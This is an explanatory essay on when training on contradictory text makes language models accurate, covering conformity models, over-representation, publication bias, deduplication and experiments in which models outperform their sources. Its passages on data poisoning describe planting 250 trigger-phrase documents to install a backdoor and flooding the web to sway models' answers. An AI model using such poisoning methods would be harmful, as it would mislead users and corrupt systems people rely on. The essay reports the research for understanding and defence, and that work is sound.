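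Schultner and colleagues tested the idea in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants made 50 choices between two colours, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. They also saw what they believed were other people's choices, which mostly favoured the better colour for some participants and the worse one for others. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92% of those who had seen the majority favour the better colour followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen it favour the worse one. Next-token training doesn't teach a base language model to make this distinction, because it rewards the model for predicting the majority's answer even when that answer is false.

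### Can a small bias undo conformity?

The S-shaped curve depends on learners being able to tell which behaviour is more common. In 2020, Thomas Morgan and Bill Thompson pointed out that people have to infer this from a few observations, and their expectations can distort the inference. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) summarise the result in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*. If everyone shares even a weak bias towards one behaviour, that bias tends to override conformity over the generations, so groups that began with different traditions end up with the same one.

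Conformity makes a group's members more alike, but it does nothing to stop the whole group from drifting. This is easiest to see for a behaviour that varies by degree, such as how much to give to a common fund. In Manning and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of what is normal is a weighted average of what they observe and what they already expect. If observation gets 95% of the weight and a shared expectation gets 5%, a group's tradition moves halfway to the expected value in 14 generations.

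With two options, conformity can resist a bias if the bias is small enough. Suppose a share of learners always take up the favoured option because they misread the majority, while the rest conform. The fishing village equation applies again, with misreaders in place of discoverers. The other option can survive at D = 1 if fewer than one ninth of learners misread the majority, but at D = 0.1 the limit is about 1.2%. Conformity weak enough to let a rare discovery spread is therefore also too weak to protect a tradition against a rare misreading.

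Morgan and Thompson allowed exceptions for cases where there is no bias or where conformity is strong. Henrich and Boyd's simulations produced strong conformity, but Manning and colleagues cite later models in which natural selection favours a moderate amount. In one, by Whitehead and Richerson, conformity grew stronger during each stable period until a change left the population unable to adapt, and populations tended towards extinction. Earlier, in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) had replied to anthropologists who held that people reconstruct ideas instead of replicating them, arguing that cultural evolution does not require replication.

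Manning and colleagues propose that groups keep arbitrary traditions by rewarding people who follow them and punishing those who don't. Copying successful people can also preserve differences between groups, but only where the local environment makes the differences useful. The objection is a serious problem for the claim that conformity explains lasting traditions. It is less of a problem for the claim that a single learner gains by following a majority that is usually right, since slightly misreading a 90% majority rarely changes which side seems larger.

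### From conditions to questions

Sampling from a language model at a temperature below 1 is conformist, so we can use the same conditions to help predict when it should make answers more accurate.

Whether copying the majority works depends partly on how long the answer has been the same. If it has been the same for a long time, people have had the chance to notice mistakes, and the better answer has had time to become common. If it changed recently, the true answer is still rare because it has had little time to spread. A training corpus may adjust more slowly than the populations in cultural evolution models. In those models each generation replaces the last, but a corpus can keep passages from before the change indefinitely.

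Feedback matters because it makes the better answer common in the first place. Henrich and Boyd contrast touching the radiator cap of an overheated engine, which people quickly learn to avoid, with spending too long in the sun, which may cause skin cancer 20 or 30 years later. Most people who write about radiator caps could have learned the danger by touching one, but hardly anyone could work out the cancer risk from their own experience. The common answer about sun exposure is therefore reliable only if writers are passing on what medical researchers found. The question "Are bats blind?" is closer to the sun exposure case, since a person can be wrong about it for life without suffering any harm.

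Whether conformity helps also depends on whether the same behaviour is best everywhere. In Nakahashi and colleagues' spatial model, conformity helps people who stay where they grew up, because it filters out the wrong behaviours that migrants bring in. Conformists who move away bring a behaviour that suits their old home but not their new one. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) make the general point in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* that following the majority usually helps when the same behaviour is best for the learner and the people they copy, and usually hurts when it isn't. Smaldino and Pérez Velilla (2025), in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, add that in a mixed society it is unclear whether a conformist should copy a majority that includes few people like them.

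A corpus mixes text from many places, so its most common answer may differ from the most common answer where the user lives. The emergency telephone number is 911 in the United States, 112 across the European Union and 000 in Australia. Callers get immediate feedback and the numbers rarely change, so writers in each country are very likely to be right. But if a user in Sydney asks for the number without saying where they are, a low temperature makes the model more likely to give whichever country's number appears most often in similar passages. Naming the country in the question makes Australian passages the relevant ones, and most of those give the correct number.

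## What do frequencies in a training corpus count?

The jury theorem and the models of cultural evolution count people, but a corpus is made up of passages, and some people write many more of them than others. Morgan and colleagues used a mathematical model to find out when it matters whether a learner counts individuals or instances of a behaviour. In their example, two members of a group of five perform behaviour A 25 times each, and the other three perform behaviour B 10 times each. B has the majority of individuals, by three to two, but A has the majority of instances, by 50 to 30.

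Next-token training counts every appearance of an answer. Every passage adds its own terms to the loss, so someone who answers a question in fifty posts has about fifty times the weight of someone who answers it in one.

### Over-representation

Let p be the share of people who hold answer A, and let r be its over-representation, the ratio by which they put it into text more often than other people put the rival answer into text. A's share of the instances is then

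p_i = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The share of people who hold A equals A's share of the instances when r = 1. If 26% of people hold A (p = 0.26) and state it three times as often as the others state B (r = 3), A makes up 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.74), or 51%, of the instances. In general, A has the majority of instances whenever p is above 1/(1 + r). With r = 10, 9.1% of people are enough.

Over-representation can also favour the truth. In the invented corpus, 60% of the passages say that bats can see. If people who know this write about it twice as often as people who don't, only 43% of people know it, so the corpus is more accurate than the population that wrote it.

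Morgan and colleagues also found that counting individuals and counting instances can lead to different outcomes even when both counts give the same majority. They set r and the strength of conformity s to 1.5, and started with 31% of a population performing A. Conformists who count individuals see 31% and adopt A with a probability of 23%, so A declines and eventually disappears. Conformists who count instances see 40% and adopt A with a probability of 36%. They also see A as the minority behavior, but its share still rises from 31% to 36% and keeps rising until everyone performs A.

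Over-representation multiplies A's odds, p/(1 − p), by r, and conformity then raises the result to the power s. For a minority behaviour, the first step raises the odds and the second lowers them. With these settings, A becomes more common if it starts above 8/35, or about 23%. Unbiased copying has no second step, so any r above 1 makes A more common in every round. At r = 1.5, a behaviour that starts at 5% reaches 75% after ten rounds.

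Researchers disagree about how often the two counts conflict in nature. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* cites an argument by Aplin and colleagues that the counts never conflicted in the available animal studies. Morgan and colleagues point to an exception in Aplin's data on great tits, where r was about 1.2, although the conflict disappeared among the birds at each feeder. An r of 1.2 changes the majority only if p is between 45% and 50%. r can be much larger in text, because a bird has to solve a puzzle again to add an instance, whereas copying an article to another website takes almost no effort.

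### Why some answers appear too often

A few prolific authors can supply much of what a corpus contains on a subject. Morgan and colleagues cite a study of 2.7 million Twitter users in which a small, very active core made extreme political views look more common than they were. Corpora in smaller languages can depend on very few publishers. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an Armenian corpus in which two news sites supply about a third of the documents. *FineWeb2* (2025) presents a web corpus covering 1,868 combinations of language and script, and reports that for 70% of these combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

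Over-representation can change even if nobody writes more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of the web text used for training comes from state-owned or state-funded media. Outlets under government editorial control supplied about 60% of the English state media pages in mid-2024 and 93% in mid-2025, mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so this shift matters mostly for questions that few other sites discuss. In Uyghur, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages.

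People also choose what to write about. Morgan and colleagues cite experiments in which stories that contained threats or aroused strong emotions survived retelling better than others. They also cite a study of Amazon reviews of cholesterol and weight loss treatments, which found that people who did well told more people about the treatment. If a treatment works for 30% of users, and those users are four times as likely as the rest to post a review, 63% of the reviews are favourable.

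Facts that everyone knows can be rare in text for the same reason. Hardly anyone writes that cows can see, because nobody doubts it. Newspapers cover far more plane crashes than safe landings, although almost every flight lands safely. People who know that bats can see may mention it only to correct someone, while the phrase "blind as a bat" appears in passages that have nothing to do with bats.

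### How publication bias makes false claims look true

Scientific papers can over-represent false answers too, because researchers and journals prefer positive results, such as finding that a drug works or that two groups differ. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim repeatedly until it accepts the claim as fact or rejects it. Each test supports a false claim with probability α and fails to support a true one with probability β. Journals publish every positive result but only a share ρ of the negative ones. Readers update their belief in the claim by Bayes' rule after each published result, without allowing for the unpublished ones.

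One of their examples uses α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1. Out of 100 tests of a false claim, 20 come out positive and are all published, along with 8 of the 80 negative results. So 20 of the 28 published results, or 71%, support the false claim. The formula for over-representation gives the same figure with p = 0.2 and r = 10.

Readers expect 60% of results to be positive if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. Each positive result therefore triples the odds they give the claim (0.6/0.2), and each negative result halves them (0.4/0.8). Suppose they initially give the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Five positive results and two negative ones, roughly the proportion among published results, multiply the odds by 3⁵/2², or about 61, which raises the probability they give the claim to 87%.

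The average published result raises belief in this false claim if 0.2 ln 3 > 0.8ρ ln 2, which happens when journals publish less than about 40% of negative results. With a more accurate test (α = 0.05 and β = 0.2), this threshold falls to about 9%.

Requiring more evidence can make a community more likely to accept a false claim. This can happen when belief in the claim tends to rise with each published result, because a longer series of results makes it less likely that a few early failures will lead the community to reject it. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.2, Nissen and colleagues found that stricter standards increased the chance of accepting a false claim when journals published less than about 30% of negative results. True claims nearly always became accepted facts.

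The model may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a negative result becomes more surprising, and so easier to publish, once most people believe a claim. Nissen and colleagues found that this effect greatly reduced the number of false facts in many cases but did not eliminate them. But researchers sometimes try several analyses and report the one that gives a positive result. If this raises the real rate of false positives from 5% to 25% without readers knowing, publishing every negative result is not enough to prevent false claims from being accepted as fact.

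Real publication rates can be as lopsided as those in the example. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 62 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, of which 38 were positive and 24 negative. Journals published 37 of the positive trials as positive, but they published only 3 of the negative trials as negative and another 5 as positive. As a result, 61% of the trials were positive, but 93% of the published ones looked positive. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes a review of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict how a cancer will develop. More than 90% reported a positive result, and fewer than 1.5% reported only negative ones.

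Once a community accepts a claim, textbooks repeat it without mentioning alternatives, and journals seldom publish further tests that only confirm it. Almost all the texts in a corpus that discuss the claim can then present it as true, even if most experiments failed to support it. Much like the readers in the model, a language model trained to predict the next token cannot learn from experiments that left no text.

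### What deduplication corrects

Before training, developers remove many repeated documents, a step called deduplication. They find identical copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each document's text. According to *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, removing identical copies alone reduced 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion.

Most developers use a method called MinHash for copies that differ slightly. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words, often five, and estimates the similarity J of two documents, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To do this quickly, it applies many hash functions, each of which selects one run from every document and selects the same run from both with probability J. FineWeb2 uses 14 groups of eight hash functions. Two documents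 count as duplicates if they match on all eight in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This is 92% for J = 0.8 but only 5% for J = 0.5. The software then keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

When a newspaper reprints an agency report under a new headline, J stays close to 1 and MinHash almost always catches the copy. But if an editor replaces every tenth word, half of the five-word runs change, J falls to about one third, and the chance of detection is 0.2%. A full paraphrase is even less likely to be caught. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, notes that MinHash can fail to match even two editions of the same book when one is a clean transcription and the other a scan in the original spelling.

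Recent training pipelines remove duplicates in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports removing identical documents, then near-identical ones, and finally passages that recur in many documents. The last two stages reduced 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using MinHash only to find likely duplicates. The software then compares these in more detail before keeping the copy from the preferred source.

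Even so, many copies remain. FineWeb, the English counterpart of FineWeb2, removes duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can count many times. Li and colleagues collected 118 million state media articles, but removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million.

Some developers restore part of the repetition, because moderately copied pages tend to be better than pages nobody copied. In K2-V2, a document with two to five copies appears three times in training, and one with more than a thousand appears ten times. FineWeb2's developers found that the most-copied documents were generally of lower quality, so they gave the most weight to the copy counts whose documents passed their quality filters most often. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese corpus, supplies optional weights that rise with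 the number of copies up to a cap. All these schemes reduce the over-representation of heavily copied text but don't eliminate it.

Deduplication can also make the most common answer false. Suppose 60 passages state that bats can see and 40 state that they are blind, but 30 of the 60 are copies of one encyclopedia entry. Removing 29 of those copies leaves 31 passages with the correct answer against 40 with the false one.

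Deduplication also fails to turn a count of instances into a count of people. *DOCKET* (2026) examines 10.8 million public comments on proposed US government rules. The 424 largest clusters of near-identical comments contain 20.3% of all the comments, and the largest cluster has about 98,000, submitted during a 2017 review of national monuments. If 98,000 different people sent that letter, deduplication counts them as one. That undercounts the people but is closer to the effective number of sources, since one organisation probably wrote the letter. Deduplication misses campaigns that vary the wording, because MinHash treats each version as a separate comment.

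Some developers therefore compare meanings as well. *DecomposeRL* (2026) prepares claims for training a fact-checking model. It uses MinHash first, then removes claims whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are too similar. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applies the same idea to whole documents about manufacturing. But two biologists who separately test a bat's vision and reach the same conclusion may also write similar reports. Removing one report discards independent evidence, and developers can't tell from the similarity of the texts whether one writer copied the other.

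Paraphrases may matter more as models improve. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites a 2024 finding that near-copies add about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, push a model's parameters in more similar directions when the model is more capable. Smaller models responded more to shared words. A claim worded fifty different ways may therefore influence a large model almost as much as fifty copies would.

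### Does flooding the web change what models answer?

Because corpus frequencies count instances of a claim, someone can try to make the claim look common by publishing it many times. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, which *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes as more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. The sites mostly repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

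A later paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, casts doubt on that figure. In its test of four chatbots in April 2025, only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited the network. It criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count some answers that identified the claims as disinformation. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered, gaps that researchers call data voids.

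Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how serious the problem is. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the answers assessed. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% in Latvian, but the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. The answers were generally factual, and the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

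These audits mostly measure what assistants find when they search the web, so they provide little evidence about training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested training directly. They collected news articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app, and found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but less.

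Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, which may have made it easier to influence. Commercial models show a similar pattern, but the cause is harder to establish for them. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one 75.3% of the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* extends the comparison to GPT-5.5 and 38 countries and finds that answers in a country's own language favour those in power more where the media are less free. Other differences between languages could contribute to this pattern.

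The evidence that repeated text affects models is therefore stronger for a whole national press than for a covert network of websites, and stronger for political tone than for particular false facts. Filtering out known propaganda sites, as TildeOpen's developers do, would solve only part of the problem. In Waight and colleagues' corpus, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because so many other sites had copied the text.

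### Why an obscure claim needs few documents

An answer's frequency in a corpus is its share of the passages on that question, so the size of the rest of the corpus does not affect it. If 20 passages give the true answer, 30 passages that give the same false answer make up 60% of the total, but if 20,000 give the true answer, it takes 30,000 false ones to reach that share. A data void is a question for which very few passages give the true answer.

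Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in which a rare trigger phrase came just before meaningless text. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce meaningless text after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

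The result makes sense if the model learns what usually follows the trigger phrase. No ordinary document contradicts the planted ones, so nonsense follows the phrase nearly every time, however large the corpus is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. In a second experiment, the phrase made a model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples in training, and further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the effect.

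Souly and colleagues did not test questions that other documents answer differently. Their result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because a great many passages contradict that claim. But there might be no passages that contradict a false claim about a minor official in a small town.

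## When does training on contradictory text yield the correct answer?

It is hard to tell whether a commercial model is more accurate than its sources, because nobody knows how accurate the millions of people who wrote its web corpus were. Researchers have instead studied smaller corpora, for which they know the correct answers and can often control the mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) began this line of work in *Transcendence* by asking whether a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them.

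### Why a low temperature can beat the best source

Their first result is that imitation alone can't make a model outscore the best expert it learns from. Suppose several experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. The model with the lowest possible loss gives each answer its average probability across the experts. Sampling from it at a temperature of 1 is like picking an expert at random for each question and repeating their answer. The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

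A lower temperature can do better because it acts as a vote. For example, two experts might each be right 40% of the time on a question with three possible answers. When they are wrong, the first always gives one of the wrong answers and the second always gives the other. A model that averages the two experts gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 30%. At T = 1 it is right 40% of the time, like either expert. This rises to 47% at T = 0.5 and 90% at T = 0.1, and greedy decoding is always right. A model of either expert alone would always be wrong under greedy decoding, because each expert gives their usual wrong answer 60% of the time.

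Zhang and colleagues prove that if greedy decoding beats the best expert, so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. They describe two situations in which greedy decoding does so. In one, the data come from a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks uniformly at random from all the answers. The best answer is still the most common, so greedy decoding makes fewer mistakes than the expert. In the other, each expert is always right about one subject and guesses about the rest. With ten such experts and four possible answers, the correct answer gets 32.5% of the probability, 10 points from the expert who knows it and 22.5 from the nine who guess. Each wrong answer gets 22.5%. On a test that covers the ten subjects equally, every expert scores 32.5% and greedy decoding scores 100%.

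Both situations depend on mistakes that don't favour any particular wrong answer, as in the plurality version of the jury theorem.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Chess is a convenient test because players have numerical ratings, which rise as they beat stronger opponents. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in games from the free website Lichess, which has a database of about a billion games. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

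At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never surpassed its players.

The developers of Maia, an earlier program that predicts human chess moves, noticed something similar. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to playing a committee of them, because the players' individual mistakes tend to average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that version's rating in fast games as 1487. Maia doesn't search ahead, so the improvement doesn't come from extra calculation.

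Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game, then lose it with one terrible move. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is likely to be the most common move in a position. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. It still missed the best move in most positions, so much of its improvement probably came from avoiding blunders.

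Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They measured how varied the moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because they compared only three datasets and few positions from the middle of a game occur often enough to measure. Variety is also an imperfect sign of independent mistakes, since a position with several good moves produces variety too.

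The same paper reports that several language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. That test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it does not show that the models outperformed their sources. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is different from finding solutions no expert could have found.

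### A hundred experts who are usually wrong

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts so that they could control exactly how much each one knew. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts such as where someone died. Because the names were invented, GPT-2 could not have learned these facts before the experiment. Each expert received its own copy of the facts, in which each fact had a fixed chance of being correct. If a fact was wrong, the correct answer was replaced with a random one of the same type, such as one country for another. They then trained GPT-2 on ten million short paragraphs generated from these copies.

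With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

More experts help because the correct answer stands out only when more than one expert gives it. Suppose that no two experts ever make the same mistake, and that the model breaks ties at random. If each expert is right 20% of the time, the most common answer is right 23% of the time with three experts and 65% of the time with ten. With 100 experts it is right practically every time, because about twenty of them give the correct answer and no wrong answer appears more than once.

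### When people write more about what they know

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always help. A model may still outperform its sources if people write mostly about subjects they understand. This removes the assumption in Zhang and colleagues' proof that every expert contributes equally to every question.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both of them at a temperature of 1. Let r be an expert's accuracy on a question and g the share of the training answers to that question that the expert wrote. Then the average over the test questions of

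(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

must be greater than zero. In other words, the expert who is more accurate on a question should tend to be the one who writes more about it.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each writes half of the answers in both fields, the model also scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, even without a low temperature. Without a low temperature, the model can beat both experts only if the expert who is more accurate on a question tends to write more of the answers to it, but this is not sufficient. If one expert is right 90% of the time in both fields and writes 80% of the answers, and the other is right 50% of the time, the model scores only 82%, which is worse than the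 better expert.

To test this route, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 subject areas. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, with a different accuracy s in each area. An expert wrote down a fact with probability

αs + (1 − α)

where α measures how closely experts keep to their own subjects. At α = 1, an expert with no knowledge of an area never writes about it. At α = 0.8, the same expert writes down 20% of the facts that come up. Across values of α from 0.8 to 1, accuracy improved as experts kept more closely to their subjects. With enough experts, it became nearly perfect even when each one knew only 1% of the facts.

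These results don't show how well the second route works against shared misconceptions. The procedure that Abreu and colleagues describe still corrupts each expert's facts separately, so the wrong answers are scattered and a vote can help. To isolate the effect of people keeping to their subjects, suppose instead that everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, and that each writer knows an area either perfectly or not at all. Writers who know a fact always write it down, while the others write the wrong answer with probability 1 − α. The truth is then over-represented by a factor of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 this factor is 5, so the truth is the more common answer if more than 16.7% of writers know it. If only 1% know it, α has to be about 0.99, so people who don't know the answer must almost never write about the question. That is plausible for questions about the proof of an obscure theorem,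 but not for the question of whether bats are blind.

A model can also use the surrounding text to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a toy corpus in which each example contains two statements. In some examples both statements are true, and in the rest the answer in each statement is random. A model can predict the second statement better if it infers from the first which kind of example it has been given, so next-token training rewards it for distinguishing truth from falsehood. This depends on true statements appearing near other true statements, and on the false ones being unpredictable.

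Abreu and colleagues describe a third route, in which a model combines facts from different experts into an answer that none of them knew. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won. Their data contained no false statements, so their experiment did not test contradictory text. On questions that required combining facts, a one-billion-parameter model was correct 34% of the time when it answered directly and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Naming the most common answer of the right type was correct 20% of the time.

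### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on text in which half of the tokens it had to predict were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Frequency matching would explain most of this increase. A model that learns that half of the tokens are noise should halve the probability it gives to each real continuation, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. It should spread the other half over tens of thousands of tokens, so the most probable token should usually stay the same.

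The pattern of errors in training labels can affect how readily a model learns them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes training a strong model on several sets of labels with the same error rate. The model often kept improving throughout training and did not reproduce the errors when they were scattered at random, but it learned them much sooner when they all fell on the longest prompts.

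Krestnikov made the most direct comparison, using small corpora in which each mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The problems involve arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. A random error changes one step of a solution, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. A coherent error comes from applying the same false rule to every problem of a type. For example, if the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, a(b + c) always becomes ab + c.

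### Why comparing two answers can mislead

A common way to test whether a model favours the truth is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This works if there is only one wrong answer, but it overstates the model's preference for the truth if there are several. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten possible errors. The model is as likely to be wrong as right, but the test compares 50% for the correct solution with 5% for a single error.

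Krestnikov's models face this situation with random errors. Each problem appears with only one error in training, but a model that can't predict which error it will be spreads probability over many plausible ones. Krestnikov therefore listed every error that the program generating the corpus could have produced for each problem, an average of 12, and calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

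A model that copies by frequency gets exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many errors are possible. The table compares the two measures. The last column includes only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats one error | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Coherent error: share of the correct solution |
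|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The comparison with one error suggests a strong preference for the truth at every model size. The summed measure shows only a modest preference, and only in the largest of these models. When the error is coherent, models of every size show no preference for the truth.

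Small models put a lot of probability on solutions that never appeared in training, so their very low shares for the correct solution don't mean that they favour wrong solutions. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution's share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million. A second corpus, in which the correct and wrong solutions belong to different problems, gave 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a coherent error at 86 million parameters. On that corpus, the preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters.

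Splitting errors among different wrong answers makes the two-answer comparison unreliable, but it helps when a model has to produce an answer. Under greedy decoding, the correct answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. This gap is larger than the ten-point difference in probability, as one would expect if probability were also split among different wrong solutions.

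### Frequency and predictability

Once a coherent error becomes more common than the truth, the model usually favours it. Krestnikov's smallest model rated the error more probable than the correct solution in 53% of problems when both were equally common, in 72% when the error made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Comparing the two solutions is fair because each problem has only one false solution. A model that matched the corpus frequencies perfectly would favour the error in every problem once the error made up more than half of the corpus, so the small model follows the majority imperfectly.

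Random errors are less harmful, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, copying by frequency would give the correct one a probability of 20%, but a model with 86 million parameters gave it 36%. With two errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 45%, compared with the 33% expected from copying by frequency.

To find out what makes models more likely to learn an error, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on false answers made by adding an offset to a product. In one corpus the offset was random. In another, one digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add, so a model could learn to predict the false answer. Krestnikov scored the models from both corpora against the same list of possible errors, about 17.5 per problem.

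| How the corpus chooses the false answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 55–57% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, in a way no model learned | 53–56% |
| From two or three digits | 48–49% |
| From one digit | 43–45% |
| One coherent rule | 49–51% |

The choice in the second row follows a fixed rule, but the models could not learn it, so its errors were as unpredictable to them as random ones. This suggests that whether an error is predictable matters more than whether it has a systematic cause.

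In the one-digit result, the 474-million-parameter model assigned about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, about 24% to the false answer chosen by the digit, and the remaining 33% to the other possible errors. It was supposed to have learned the false answer, but still favored the correct one. The correct answer's low share could mean that the model had partly adopted the false system, or just that it was less sure of the arithmetic. The saved results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the corpora also contained different problems.

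Some consistent errors compete less successfully with the correct answer than others. One false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in each problem and left the other steps correct. Between the correct solution and the one that followed this rule, the correct solution received 56% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 63% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. A false rule may be weaker when it contradicts fewer steps, but no experiment has isolated that effect.

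### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models favour answers that are easier to compress, and that they resist a false system more strongly when its description is longer. Two experiments seemed to support this. Replacing one false rule with two competing ones raised the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%. Giving one false rule a table of 64 constants instead of a single constant raised the correct solution's share against the error in the corpus from 56% to 72%.

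Both increases disappeared under the summed measure. The correct share stayed at 48% when the second rule was added and fell slightly, from 56% to 51%, with the longer table. The models had spread their probability over more errors without assigning more to the correct answer. The latest version therefore presents compression only as a possible interpretation.

Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference for truth appears at every size and that coherent errors do better than the truth at equal frequency. The false solutions in the original test were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Comparing solutions of equal length removed most of the difference.

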